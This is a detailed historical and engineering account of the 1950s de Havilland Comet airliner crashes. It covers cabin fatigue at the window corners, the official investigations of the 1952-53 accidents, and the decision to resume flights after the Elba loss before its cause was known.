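# The de Havilland Comet crashes and the investigation that found their cause

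## The aircraft, its pressure cabin and what was known about metal fatigue

The de Havilland Comet was a British four-engined airliner and the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. On 10 January 1954 a Comet registered G-ALYP (the Elba aircraft, also called Yoke Peter from the last two letters of its registration) broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea off Elba. On 8 April a second Comet, G-ALYY (the Naples aircraft, or Yoke Yoke), was lost near Naples at about the same point in its climb. All 56 people on the two aircraft died. Neither crew had reported trouble, neither aircraft carried a flight recorder, and most of the evidence lay on the bed of the Mediterranean. By September 1954 the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough (RAE), a government laboratory, had attributed the Elba loss to metal fatigue, which is cracking and failure under repeated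 loads that are each too small to break the part when applied once. This was surprising because both aircraft were young. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights, each of which raised and released the cabin pressure once, and the Naples aircraft had made 900. The makers had expected about 10,000, and the regulators had shared their confidence.

### The Comet

De Havilland, an aircraft maker with its own engine subsidiary, built only military aircraft during the war. Its chief designer, Ronald Bishop, later explained that after several years of work on jet fighters, the firm saw little sense in returning to civil work with another conventional airliner. His account is in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), which contains the findings of the public inquiry that Lord Cohen held in October and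 November 1954 (the Cohen inquiry).

Design work had begun by the end of September 1946. In January 1947 British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state-owned long-distance airline, and the Minister of Supply agreed to buy the aircraft on the basis of its drawings. This let de Havilland start preparing for production two and a half years before a prototype first flew, on 27 July 1949. BOAC began proving flights in April 1951, and the aircraft later lost off Elba opened the passenger service on 2 May 1952. By April 1954 Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours.

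The Comet's attraction was its speed. It carried 36 passengers at about 490 mph and, according to the metallurgist Withey's *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (2019), halved the London to Tokyo journey to a day and a half. But turbojets are efficient only at high altitude, so the designers had to take the aircraft above 35,000 ft, double the cruising height of the airliners then in service. The four Ghost engines also produced thrust of only about twice their own weight, compared with more than six times for a comparable engine today, so the structure had to be as light as possible to leave enough capacity for fuel and passengers.

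At 40,000 ft the outside air pressure is about 2.7 lb per square inch, so passengers need a pressurised cabin. De Havilland kept the cabin at the pressure found at 8,000 ft, about 10.9 lb per square inch, and the cabin wall had to withstand the difference. The pressure controls limited this difference to 8.25 lb per square inch, which the engineers called P, and a safety valve opened at 8.5. P was about 50 per cent higher than the pressure difference in airliners then in general use.

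### How pressure loads the cabin

A pressure cabin is, near enough, a thin-walled tube with closed ends, and the air inside tries to split it lengthwise. Take a slice of the tube one inch long and imagine cutting it in half along a diameter. The pressure pushes the halves apart with a force equal to P times the diameter, or P × 2r. Only the skin holds them together, at one place on each side, and the metal at those two places has a combined area of 2t, where t is the skin thickness. Force divided by area gives the hoop stress, the pull running round the circumference:

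hoop stress = pressure × radius / skin thickness

(A cut straight across the tube gives the lengthwise stress in the same way. The force on the end is P × πr², the ring of metal resisting it has an area of 2πrt, and the answer comes out at exactly half the hoop stress.)

*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) gives the Comet's dimensions and describes tests at the RAE that cracked a sister aircraft over many thousands of pressure cycles. The fuselage was 10 ft 3 in across, so r is 61.5 in. The skin was 0.028 in thick over most of the cabin and 0.036 in along the sides, where the windows were. The cabin pressure therefore pushes the two halves of each one-inch slice of fuselage apart with a force of about 1,015 lb, and the stress is about 18,100 lb per square inch in the thinner skin and 14,100 in the thicker.

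Those stresses seem to leave a wide margin. The Cohen inquiry took the breaking strength of the alloy as about 65,000 lb per square inch, so the plain skin was stressed to a little over a quarter of it at working pressure. Even at twice that pressure the formula gives 36,200, and the specification required the alloy to reach 44,800 before it took a permanent stretch of 0.1 per cent. The formula also shows that the designers had to accept higher stress to fly higher, which raises the pressure, or to save weight by thinning the skin.

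Withey repeated the calculation in metric units and got the equivalent of about 18,600 lb per square inch for the thin skin, which agrees well enough. But he notes that the RAE measured a general stress of only about 10,000, and suggests that the cabin's ribs and stringers may account for the gap. The formula does not include either. The Comet had a hoop-shaped frame every 21 inches and a lengthwise stiffener, or stringer, about every 5.5 inches, glued to the skin with an adhesive called Redux. These take some of the load off the skin.

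The hoop-stress formula also leaves out several things that can raise the stress. The Comet's cabin had windows measuring 16.6 by 14 inches, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches, as well as doors, larger escape hatches, and two openings in the roof over the aerials of the automatic direction finder (the ADF windows). The metal beside each opening had to carry the load that the missing skin would have carried. The structure around each window also had to absorb an outward push of more than 1,800 lb from the pressure on the pane. Over the wing, the floor formed the bottom of the pressure cabin, so the cabin was not a complete cylinder there, and Atkinson and colleagues thought that the resulting distortion might have made things worse in that section. The loads of flying and landing also bent the whole fuselage. The formula therefore gives a fair estimate of the average stress in plain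 skin but cannot predict the stress at a window corner.

### Fatigue, stress concentration and scatter

By 1950 engineers had known for about a century that repeated loads can break metal even when each load is below the metal's strength. This process, called fatigue, had broken railway axles in the nineteenth century and damaged military aircraft during the Second World War. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, sat with three technical assessors, who wrote him a short note on fatigue. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation printed it as an appendix to his report, and it is a useful guide to what a well-informed engineer regarded as settled in 1954.

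The assessors said that in every fatigue failure, the nearer the stress in each cycle comes to the stress that would break the metal in a single pull, the fewer cycles the metal will survive. To measure this, engineers load and unload a batch of similar specimens, each at a chosen stress, until they break. They then plot a curve of stress against the number of cycles. For steel the curve flattens out, so that below a certain stress the metal lasts indefinitely. Aluminium alloys generally have no such limit, so a cabin made of one has a finite life however gently the airline treats it. The designer must make sure that this life is much longer than the aircraft's time in service.

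Nearly all practical experience of metal fatigue came from failures after many cycles. Engine parts and other fast machinery go through millions of cycles, so designers keep the stress in them low, and when they fail they show the familiar marks of a process that has gone on for some time. Failure after a few thousand cycles at high stress was rare, since hardly anyone designs a component to have a short life. The assessors pointed out that it is also harder to recognise, because the crack has existed only briefly and most of the usual symptoms are missing.

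Fatigue life falls steeply as stress rises. In 1963 Paris and Erdogan published a law under which a crack's growth in each cycle is proportional to the product of the stress range and the square root of the crack's length, raised to a power. Withey used the RAE's measurements on Comet cabins to estimate that power at about 5. At a given length, a crack therefore grows about 1.6 times as fast under 10 per cent more stress, and 32 times as fast under twice the stress. Engineers in 1952 could not have done this calculation, but they had the curve, which showed that a small patch of skin at twice the average stress can have a tiny fraction of the average life.

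A stress concentration is a small region where the stress is well above the average. Holes and corners cause them because the tension in the skin has to pass around the opening, which concentrates it in the metal at the edge. In a wide flat sheet pulled in one direction, the stress at the edge of a small round hole is three times the stress far from the hole. In a pressurised tube, the lengthwise tension reduces this factor to 2.5, because the stress at the edge is three times the hoop stress minus the lengthwise stress, which is half the hoop stress. If an opening has corners, the stress is much higher when their radius is small. Atkinson and colleagues put the general level of stress at the corners of the Comet's windows and hatches at two to three times the level elsewhere in the fuselage.

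Stress concentrations can also compound each other. A rivet hole in the middle of a lightly stressed panel may do no harm, but the Comet's builders riveted the window surrounds to the skin at the corners, where the stress was already high. Atkinson and colleagues thought that the sharp edge of a countersunk hole might multiply the local stress again, perhaps by three. The assessors said that designers can foresee some inequalities of stress and allow for them. Others come from imperfect workmanship or from the joints themselves, and the only protection against these is cautious design and very careful inspection.

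For most of a cabin's life, inspection cannot show that it will fail from fatigue. In the RAE's later tests, the inspectors had stripped the paint from the window corners and knew exactly where to look, yet many of the cracks were about a quarter of an inch long when they first saw them. According to Atkinson and colleagues, a crack of that length meant that about 90 per cent of the life had gone.

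The third difficulty is scatter, the spread in fatigue life among nominally identical parts under the same loading. Sheet metal of one nominal gauge varies in thickness, and no two riveted joints are quite alike. The Cohen inquiry heard that when the stress is high and lives are short, experience suggested a range of at least 9 to 1. If the weakest of a large batch of cabins failed at 2,000 flights, the strongest might reach 18,000, with most spread around some value in between. Testing a single cabin gives one value from that range, with no way to tell whether it is near the low end or the high end. Testing a large number of cabins would in principle solve this, but it is close to impossible with something that big.

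### The rules of 1952

The Air Registration Board (ARB) set the British airworthiness requirements, examined new aircraft against them and advised the Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation on certificates. It was a company to which the minister had delegated the technical side of airworthiness, and aircraft operators, constructors and insurers each had four members on its council. The Air Safety Board, a separate panel of five with no statutory powers, advised the minister on safety in general. Lord Brabazon, the ARB's chairman, also sat on the Air Safety Board, as did Arnold Hall, the RAE's director, who would later lead the investigation.

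The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation set two requirements for a pressure cabin, both as multiples of its working pressure, P. The cabin had to survive a proof test, a single loading to 1⅓P (11 lb per square inch for the Comet), without permanent deformation. It also had to be designed for 2P (16.5 lb per square inch), at which the material was allowed to reach its breaking strength. The International Civil Aviation Organisation and the British rules for military transports used the same figures. De Havilland exceeded these requirements by designing the cabin for 2½P and testing sections of it to 2P.

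Both requirements concern a load applied once. There was also a very general rule about fatigue. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, cites it in its case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*: the British requirements of January 1948 said that disastrous fatigue failure of the primary structure had to be extremely unlikely. The FAA suggests that the Comet accidents could be attributed to non-compliance with this rule. That is true with hindsight, but it seems a little hard on de Havilland. The pressure rules set no repeated-loading test by which a designer could show that a cabin complied, and everyone concerned thought that the Comet did.

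De Havilland, the ARB and other experts all believed that a cabin which survived a test to twice its working pressure (2P) undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. Lord Cohen recorded the belief without spelling out the reasoning, but it can be reconstructed. If nothing gave way at 2P, no part of the cabin should bear more than about half its breaking stress in ordinary flight. The cabin goes through one pressure cycle per flight, so 10,000 cycles would cover the ten years of service that de Havilland had in mind. Engine parts endure millions of cycles, so 10,000 at half the breaking stress looked like light duty.

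The first step is the weak one because it assumes that stress rises in proportion to pressure everywhere in the skin, up to 2P. At a window corner, the metal can instead stretch slightly during the test and transfer the extra load to the surrounding metal. The cabin then survives 2P even though every flight loads the corner to well over half its breaking stress.

Official opinion began to change too late to affect the Comet's design. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, until about the middle of 1952 nobody had realised that pressure cabins might need any precaution against fatigue beyond the static tests. By then the Comet was already carrying passengers. In October 1952 a committee concerned with military aircraft drafted a requirement for 10,000 repeated loadings, and in June 1953 the ARB proposed 15,000 applications of 1¼P for civil aircraft. The 15,000 applications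 represented the pressurisations in an aircraft's life, and the extra quarter of P allowed for scatter.

The proposed 25 per cent margin was a sensible first attempt, but it might not have been enough. On Withey's fifth-power law, 25 per cent more stress shortens the life by a factor of about three, which is also roughly the distance from the middle of a 9-to-1 range to its weak end. The margin would therefore just about have protected the weakest cabin in the fleet if the test cabin was typical, but not if it was one of the strong ones. This estimate is rough, because the law describes the growth of an existing crack and leaves out the time a crack takes to form.

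Wing fatigue had received attention several years earlier, which largely explains why engineers who considered fatigue in the Comet thought about its wings. Between 1949 and 1951, designers and airlines came to accept that airframes have a limited life, after turbulence caused the wings of certain transport aircraft to fail unexpectedly early. Researchers developed ways to measure the frequency and strength of gusts. Repeated-loading tests of transport wings became normal practice, and de Havilland carried out the Comet's in close co-operation with the RAE.

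Charles Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering, told the Cohen inquiry that fatigue from gusts in the wing had seemed much more likely than fatigue in the pressure cabin, because the load on the cabin changes much less often. A wing flexes with every gust, while the cabin is pressurised only once per flight. That difference is real, but fatigue life also depends on the stress in each cycle. A cabin with badly overstressed corners can fail after a few thousand cycles, and engineers had the least experience with fatigue at such short lives. The RAE was no better placed to notice the danger, because until the day of the Naples loss its work on the Comet had been mainly advisory and had dealt entirely with fatigue in the wings.

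## The accidents of 1952 and 1953 and their official explanations

Three Comets had serious accidents in the type's first year of passenger service, before the Elba loss. Two ran off the end of a runway while trying to take off, and the third broke up in a thunderstorm. Official investigators attributed the take-off accidents to the pilots, and the break-up to the storm or to the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it. They did not suspect the pressure cabin in any of the three. Fatigue played no part in the take-off accidents and is unlikely to have caused the break-up, although some later accounts treat all three as early signs of the fatigue problem that investigators missed.

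### The take-offs at Rome and Karachi

On 26 October 1952 Captain Harry Foote began his take-off from Ciampino airport, Rome, in the BOAC Comet G-ALYZ, bound for Cairo. It was dark and raining, and he had no visible horizon. According to a summary of the official report in the first issue of *Aviation Safety Digest* (1953), an Australian government bulletin, Foote raised the nose wheel at 75 to 80 knots and pulled the aircraft off the ground at 112 knots. The left wing dropped, the aircraft began to judder, and a few seconds later it was back on its main wheels. Foote was convinced that the engines had lost thrust, and with the end of the runway approaching he closed the throttles. The undercarriage hit a mound of earth and the Comet slid about 270 yards over rough ground, stopping within 10 yards of the boundary fence. Fuel poured out of the left wing but did not ignite. Nobody died, and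 two passengers had slight injuries.

The engines had given full power throughout, according to the crew's instrument readings. But the nose had been much too high, and investigators found scrape marks from the tail bumper along the last 650 yards of the runway, some of them 40 ft long.

Pilots had little margin for error in how far they raised the nose during take-off. In a normal run the fuselage tilted up by 2 or 3 degrees once the nose wheel was clear, and by 6 to 6½ degrees as the aircraft left the ground. De Havilland's tests showed that a pilot could hold 6 degrees for the whole run with good results, but at 9 degrees the wing partly stalled.

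A wing's lift increases with the angle at which it meets the air, but only up to a point. Beyond that angle the wing stalls, meaning that the air separates from its upper surface, lift falls and drag rises sharply. When the pilot raises the nose in flight, the aircraft usually starts to climb, which offsets part of the increase in angle. On the runway the aircraft can only travel horizontally, so each degree the nose rises adds a full degree to the wing's angle, and the wing can stall before takeoff.

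The Comet had little thrust to spare for the extra drag. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation gives each engine a static thrust of 5,000 lb, or 20,000 lb in all, which is less than a fifth of the aircraft's maximum weight of 107,000 lb. Every extra 1,000 lb of drag therefore took away a twentieth of the force available to accelerate it. The lost acceleration would have felt to the pilot much like an engine failure. To recover, the pilot had to push the nose well down, which is not an obvious response near the end of a runway.

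The same thing happened four months later to Canadian Pacific's Comet CF-CUN. The aircraft was on its way to Australia to open a service from Sydney to Vancouver, according to Australian Aviation's *Profile*. At 3.35 a.m. on 3 March 1953 it ran off the end of the runway at Karachi, crashed into a dry river bed and burned. All 11 people on board died.

The Department of Civil Aviation's *Aviation Safety Digest No 2* (1953) described the accident from a press release, because the Pakistani court of inquiry's report had not yet arrived. Witnesses had seen the nose unusually high for almost the whole run, and there were tail-bumper marks on this runway too. The pilot appears to have realised his mistake and lowered the nose. The aircraft was just beginning to lift when its right-hand wheels hit a culvert outside the perimeter fence. The court attributed the accident to the high nose. It also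 thought the pilot, who had little experience with Comets, had contributed by choosing to take off at night at the maximum weight permitted in those conditions.

### Whether it was pilot error

The official report attributed the Ciampino accident to an error of judgment by the captain, Foote, who it said had not realised how high the nose was. BOAC moved him from jets to the Avro York, a piston-engined freighter. Peter Duffey, a Comet first officer who had helped fly G-ALYZ out from Britain that day, still objected almost 70 years later. He said in Flight Safety Australia's *Reprise* that the report had damaged Foote's reputation and that "we knew it at the time".

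Duffey had three technical objections. First, the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows a pilot whether the aircraft is level, had no markings for pitch, and the pilot lost sight of the natural horizon when the nose was up. Second, the hydraulic controls felt the same at any speed. On older aircraft the air pushed back on the control column, and pushed harder at higher speeds, but the Comet's pilot felt only the resistance of a 20 lb spring. Third, the wing produced so much drag at high angles that raising the nose slightly too far could be disastrous. Duffey concluded that the aircraft's design caused pilots to make this mistake.

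Duffey is one witness, speaking about a colleague he admired, and some of the evidence goes against Foote. BOAC's training manual warned pilots that an exaggerated tail-down attitude would lead to poor acceleration, and Foote did not refer to his airspeed indicator when he felt that the aircraft was not gaining speed. But Duffey's case also has support from the time. In October 1953 the Department of Civil Aviation noted that the inquiries had blamed the pilot in both accidents, then asked whether the Comet made it too easy to reach a dangerous attitude. It pointed out that a military jet has enough surplus power to climb away with its nose high, whereas the Comet could not accelerate at all above a critical angle. It also reported that some people blamed the lack of feel in the controls. It suggested better training and an instrument to show the pilot that he was nearing the critical angle.

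De Havilland had tried slats, which are movable surfaces along the wing's leading edge, on the prototype, but they made little difference to the stalling speed and it discarded them as too complicated. After the accidents it gave the wing a drooped leading edge, first testing the shape on the prototype with wooden frames and wood screws. A drooped edge points further down into the oncoming air, so at high angles the air bends more gently onto the upper surface and stays attached for longer. The pilot can then raise the nose further before the wing stalls. The change slightly reduced cruising speed, and de Havilland made it standard. BOAC meanwhile told its crews to allow another 1,000 ft for take-off and to keep the nose wheels on the runway until they had reached a safe flying speed.

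These changes are better evidence about the cause than the argument over blame is. The tail-bumper marks at Ciampino put it beyond reasonable doubt that the nose was too high, but that finding did not explain why an experienced captain could raise it that far without knowing. Warning pilots was not enough either. Captain John Pentland, who commanded the Karachi aircraft, had heard about the Rome accident directly from John Cunningham, de Havilland's test pilot. He had never made a night take-off in a Comet at maximum weight, and he made the same mistake. He would probably have survived if the wing had tolerated the error.

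### The break-up near Calcutta

On 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the first passenger service, BOAC's Comet G-ALYV took off from Calcutta for Delhi on its way from Singapore to London. The captain knew there was a thunderstorm in the area and had flown in similar weather before. Six minutes after takeoff, as the aircraft climbed towards 7,500 ft, radio contact ceased. People on the ground saw it come down in flames through the rain. All 43 on board died.

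The Indian court of inquiry reported on 26 May, 24 days after the crash. It found that the airframe had failed in flight through a thundersquall because of overstressing, which could have been caused by severe gusts or by the pilot over-controlling the aircraft or losing control of it. According to the FAA, the court also advised a more thorough examination of the wreckage to find which part broke first. It also wanted de Havilland to consider giving the controls more feel, so that a pilot could sense how hard he was loading the structure. Duffey had described the same lack of feel on take-off, and it was now suspected of contributing to a break-up in flight.

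The wreckage went to Farnborough, where the RAE spent several months laying it out on a hangar floor in the shape of the aircraft. *Press Visit to R.A.E*, the RAE's notes for journalists dated 20 January 1954, explains the method. Investigators had plotted on a map where each piece fell, which let them deduce the order in which the pieces had come off. They then looked for scratches, dents and paint marks that one part had left on another. Fire had gutted the main wreckage, but blistered paint and smoke marks helped them work out which parts had burned before breaking and which after.

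The investigators ruled out lightning and explosion, and concluded that the fire had followed the structural failure. One side of the tailplane had broken first, then the other, and shortly afterwards one wing and then the other. They found no structural weakness. The remaining explanations were that something had put the aircraft into a very abnormal condition of flight, or that it had met weather which "would have broken any aeroplane". The Indian court had left open much the same choice eight months earlier. The investigators could establish the order of failure from the wreckage, but not how strong the gusts had been or what the pilot had done with the controls.

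### Could it have been fatigue?

By the time of that press visit, the Elba aircraft had been lost for ten days, and the explanation of the Calcutta crash began to look less certain. In March 1954 the Air Safety Board, advising on whether Comets should fly again, wrote that the Calcutta disaster was completely accounted for. In the same sentence it said that it could not exclude "some other cause which was possibly common to both disasters". (The FAA quotes these words but credits them to the minister.) The two claims seem hard to reconcile, because if an unknown cause might have destroyed the Calcutta aircraft, the storm did not completely account for its loss.

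Lord Cohen reconsidered the Calcutta crash after the RAE identified fatigue in the Elba aircraft. He noted that nobody had suspected cabin fatigue in 1953, and found that the evidence before him gave "no sufficient reason for doubting" the Indian court's conclusion. The official cause has never changed. However, the FAA calls Calcutta the first of three structural break-ups and includes the aircraft in its explanation of how fatigue at the window corners destroyed Comets. Military Wiki goes further and says that investigators incorrectly blamed the first loss on the weather. UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes* says that seven Comets had crashed "under unknown circumstances" by 1954, but this total presumably includes the two take-off accidents, whose circumstances were well known.

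A rough calculation shows why cabin fatigue is an unlikely cause of the Calcutta accident. Air pressure is about 14.7 lb per square inch at sea level, close to Calcutta's elevation, and 11.1 at 7,500 ft. Even if the cabin had stayed at ground pressure throughout the climb, the pressure difference across its skin would have been only about 3.6 lb per square inch, or 43 per cent of P. The Elba aircraft was near 27,000 ft, where the outside pressure is about 5 lb per square inch and the difference can reach the full P.

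A crack spreads suddenly when the stress multiplied by the square root of the crack's length reaches a critical value, so at 43 per cent of a given stress, a crack would have to be more than five times as long to spread this way. G-ALYV had flown in from Rangoon that afternoon, and if it cruised at its usual height, its cabin pressure was close to P. For cabin pressure alone to have caused the break-up, the skin would have had to survive that flight and then burst on the next one at less than half the pressure.

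The aircraft was also very young, with a total flying time of 1,649 hours according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYV, Saturday 2 May 1953*. If its flights were as long on average as those of the Elba aircraft, it had made a little under 600 pressurised flights, about two-thirds as many as the Naples aircraft and fewer than half as many as the Elba aircraft. Fatigue life varies so widely that this low number of flights cannot rule out an early fatigue failure, but it makes one less likely.

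Neither argument is conclusive, because cabin pressure was not the only load on the fuselage. Gusts also bend it, and a cabin with a long crack might break in a storm that an undamaged one would survive. But the storm would then be part of the cause, and this explanation fits poorly with the RAE's reconstruction, in which the tailplane failed first.

Duffey suspects the tailplane. He had seen mechanics at Heathrow replacing Comet tailplanes because of premature cracking, and he thinks the Calcutta crash should have led to a grounding even without the two losses off Italy. The calculation about cabin pressure does not affect this theory, and the order of failure is at least consistent with it. But the theory lacks evidence from the aircraft that crashed. Cracks in other tailplanes were a good reason to examine this one closely, but the RAE, which had it in the hangar, reported no structural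 weakness. Cohen's view of the Indian finding therefore still seems right, although the cause of the overstressing remains unknown.

### What the findings did to the search for causes

The Indian court took only 24 days but handled its uncertainty well. It said that overstressing had broken the aircraft, admitted that it could not tell whether gusts or the pilot had caused it, and asked for work that might settle the question. The Ciampino investigators had stronger evidence of what had happened, but they blamed the captain's judgment when they should also have asked why the aircraft had given him so little warning.

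A longer investigation of any of the three accidents would probably not have exposed the weakness in the cabin. The evidence from the take-off accidents pointed to the wing and the controls, and the Calcutta wreckage pointed to the tailplane. De Havilland began repeated-loading tests of the cabin in July 1953 in response to the new official proposals on pressure cabins, not to an accident.

The official explanations made it easier to treat fatigue and accident investigation as separate subjects. At the press visit of January 1954, the RAE showed journalists its fatigue laboratory and the Calcutta wreckage as two "widely different" examples of its work. It wrote in its notes that the accident probably had nothing to do with fatigue. The Comet being fatigue-tested at Farnborough that day was a worn-out prototype, and the test loads simulated gusts in flight.

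## The loss off Elba, the return to service without a known cause, and the loss off Naples

BOAC took its Comets out of passenger service the day after the Elba crash and put them back ten weeks later without knowing why the aircraft had broken up. Sixteen days after that, another Comet crashed off Naples. The people who approved the return to service had examined the fleet closely and made many changes, but they had worked from a list of the causes they could think of while most of the Elba wreckage was still on the sea bed.

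### The flight of 10 January 1954

The Elba aircraft left Ciampino at 0931 GMT with 29 passengers and six crew, on the last leg of a scheduled flight from Singapore to London. Its captain, Alan Gibson, was 31 and had commanded Comets for 159 hours. BOAC had complimented him on his conduct during a forced landing in 1951. The weather was good. There may have been some clear-air turbulence near a jet stream, but less than aircraft often meet in cloud.

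The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation reconstructed the flight from radio messages and witness accounts. At 0950 the crew reported that they were over the Orbetello beacon. About a minute later they called another BOAC aircraft, whose captain heard "George How Jig from George Yoke Peter did you get my" and then nothing. He thought the transmission had stopped, not that another aircraft had interrupted it. The Comet was probably approaching 27,000 ft at the time.

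Witnesses on Elba saw wreckage, part of it in flames, fall into the sea at about 1000, according to Lord Cohen. The nine-minute gap implies an average fall speed of 50 ft per second, or about 34 mph. Large pieces of an airliner fall much faster than that, so at least one of the two times is probably a few minutes out.

Nothing in the aircraft's recent history explained the loss. Fuel had spilled during refuelling at Karachi and again at Beirut, and a warning light and the automatic temperature control were out of order, but Lord Cohen found that none of this contributed to the loss. Two months earlier, after repairing the passenger door, engineers had given the fuselage a proof test at 11 lb per square inch. The aircraft flew another 474 hours before it broke up. A proof test can show that no crack is yet long enough to burst the cabin at the test pressure, but not whether one will grow long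 enough over the next few hundred flights.

Italian boats recovered 15 bodies. Two pathologists from the University of Pisa, Antonio Fornari and Folco Domenici, concluded that the victims had died from hitting parts of the aircraft. They also found serious injuries from deceleration and explosive decompression (the sudden loss of cabin pressure). The victims appeared to have been burned after they died. These findings suggested that the cabin had burst before fire reached the passengers, but could not show why it burst.

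### A voluntary suspension

On 11 January, BOAC's chairman told the Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation, Alan Lennox-Boyd, that the airline was suspending its normal Comet passenger services to examine the fleet. Lennox-Boyd agreed but did not ground the aircraft himself. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates, he told the House of Commons that doing so would have meant withdrawing the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Two French airlines also stopped carrying passengers in their Comets. The Royal Canadian Air Force, which did not run a public service, saw no need to withdraw its own.

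Because the certificate remained in force, the law did not require anyone to find the cause before flights resumed. Lennox-Boyd accepted that he would have considerable responsibility for the restart, but said he knew the value of the service and wanted action as early as possible. He expected to have to decide long before the public inquiry reported.

Fatigue was among the possibilities from the start. *Comets grounded for Examination* (1954), a newsreel script dated 15 January, describes engineers stripping down each aircraft and testing its parts for signs of metal fatigue. In the Commons, Frank Beswick, who spoke for the opposition on aviation, asked Lennox-Boyd to correct press reports of corroded metal and "similar speculation" about fatigue. Lennox-Boyd replied that he had drawn no conclusions and that people should attach as much importance to one possibility as to another. He would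 not rule out sabotage either.

By the time of that exchange, engineers had examined four aircraft and found nothing to explain the accident. This was weak evidence against fatigue, because inspectors may not see fatigue damage until most of the cabin's life is over.

### The Abell Committee's six causes

On the day it suspended services, BOAC held a meeting at London Airport that set up a committee under Charles Abell, with members from BOAC, de Havilland and the ARB. The committee was to decide what modifications the Comet needed before BOAC could properly ask the Minister to let it carry passengers again. It could do this without wreckage and without knowing what had destroyed the Elba aircraft.

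The committee drew up six possible main causes. Abell later described them to the Cohen inquiry.

| Possible cause | What the committee had in mind | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Flutter, a dangerous vibration of the control surfaces | A failure or looseness in the mechanism linking a surface to its hydraulic unit | Special inspection of the mechanism, the surfaces and their balance arms |
| Failure of the main structure | Abnormally high loads, especially from gusts | Survey of every part that earlier experience made suspect |
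| Flying controls | Faults in the hydraulic units or in the mechanical links to them | Examination of many possible faults, with special investigations |
| Fatigue | Mainly the wing, and one or two other parts | One modification and two special inspections, all of the wing |
| Explosive decompression | Defective window panels, and damage to the cabin from such things as loading steps | Review of damage records and repair methods |
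| Engine installation | Fire | Removal of every fire risk the members could imagine |

The inspections and tests led to many modifications to the engines and other parts. The report of the inquiry does not match each modification to a cause. Engineers fitted high-tensile steel plate around parts of the engines, level with the turbine discs, in case a turbine blade broke off, although de Havilland's engine company had no record of a blade failing in a Ghost engine of this type. The company's chief engineer later called this change possibly a wise precaution, and noted that it was made before anyone had examined the engines of the Elba aircraft.

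When the committee finished, it still considered fire the most likely cause. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation gives no reason, but there are two possible ones. The first message to reach the harbour authority on Elba was that an aircraft had exploded in the air and crashed in flames, and the Comet's engines were inside its wings, close to the fuel. Investigators later found from the wreckage that the fire had started after the cabin broke up.

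The committee also had good reason to worry about the wing. At about the time of the accident, cracks had appeared near the wheel wells of the prototype under test at Farnborough, after the equivalent of 6,700 flying hours. The Elba aircraft had flown 3,681 hours, or 55 per cent of that. Fatigue lives vary so much that a wing failure at that age was quite possible.

By comparison, the cabin seemed safe. In 1953, a test section had cracked only after de Havilland loaded it 18,000 times, 14 times the number of pressurised flights the Elba aircraft had made. Even a cabin with a ninth of that life should have lasted 2,000 flights. Ronald Bishop and Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer, thought the test removed any doubt. They were wrong about what it proved, but on the figures they had, the margin looked large enough to cover the variation in fatigue life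 between cabins.

The committee therefore considered both fatigue and decompression as possible causes, but in different parts of the aircraft. It looked for fatigue mainly in the wing, and its main concern about decompression was a faulty window panel. In fact, the Elba aircraft's cabin skin failed from fatigue beside an opening, which caused the decompression.

### From the committee to the first passengers

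Abell sent his report to BOAC's operations director on 17 February. Two days later the chairman forwarded it to Lennox-Boyd. He wrote that if no further indication of the cause emerged before the work was complete, BOAC would have taken every possible step before putting the Comets back into service. On this reasoning, BOAC could resume flights without knowing the cause of the crash, unless a new clue emerged.

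Both of the Minister's advisory boards agreed. Lord Brabazon wrote for the ARB that no definite reason for the accident had been found, but that modifications were under way to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The board saw no reason why passenger services should not resume once these were complete and had passed flight tests.

The inquiry's report dates Brabazon's letter 4 April, which is almost certainly a mistake for 4 March. By 4 April, Comets had been carrying passengers again for 12 days, but Brabazon wrote of the resumption as still to come. Lennox-Boyd also told the Commons on 8 March that he had received the advice of both boards, as Hansard (1954) records.

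The Air Safety Board gave its advice on 5 March. It admitted that nobody had found a cause that satisfactorily explained the Elba disaster. But it saw no justification for special restrictions, since "everything humanly possible" had been done to maintain the desired standard of safety.

The two boards that approved the Comet's return to service seem to have relied on much the same work, so their agreement added less assurance than two separate investigations would have. The ARB had representatives on the Abell Committee, and Brabazon also sat on the Air Safety Board. The rest of the committee came from BOAC and de Havilland, which both had a strong interest in flying the Comet again. None of this suggests that anyone acted in bad faith.

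Lennox-Boyd announced in a debate about airline policy that Comets would return to the Johannesburg route on 23 March, subject to satisfactory flight tests. John Rankin, an opposition member, welcomed this but asked whether it implied criticism of the failure to ground the aircraft for a similar overhaul after "the first serious accident", presumably one before Elba. Lennox-Boyd did not think so, and defended BOAC's conduct.

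The first aircraft left for Johannesburg on the scheduled day with a full cabin of 36 passengers, according to The Press's *Comet Flights Resume* (1954). The Spectator (1954) later reported that some people with Comet bookings had waited for the Comet to return to service rather than take a slower aircraft.

By then the Navy had recovered the floating wreckage, the cabin's rear pressure dome, parts of the rear fuselage, the engines and the centre section of the wing. The engines had reached de Havilland's works only two days before. The wing section did not arrive at Farnborough until 5 April, and the front of the cabin followed ten days later. Lennox-Boyd had told the Commons on 8 March that the Navy still had several radar contacts off Elba to identify.

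### How much risk remained

A simple calculation shows what it meant to resume flights on this basis. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody is known to have made the calculation at the time. Suppose that the fleet has flown 25,000 hours and had one unexplained loss, and that the modifications remove 60 per cent of the chance that it will happen again. The expected rate of loss is then:

(1 / 25,000) × (1 − 0.60) = 1 loss in 62,500 hours

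The Elba aircraft averaged about 2.9 hours per pressurised flight, so this is roughly one loss in 22,000 flights. If the fleet kept flying at the average rate of its first 20 months in passenger service, it would lose an aircraft to this cause about every four years.

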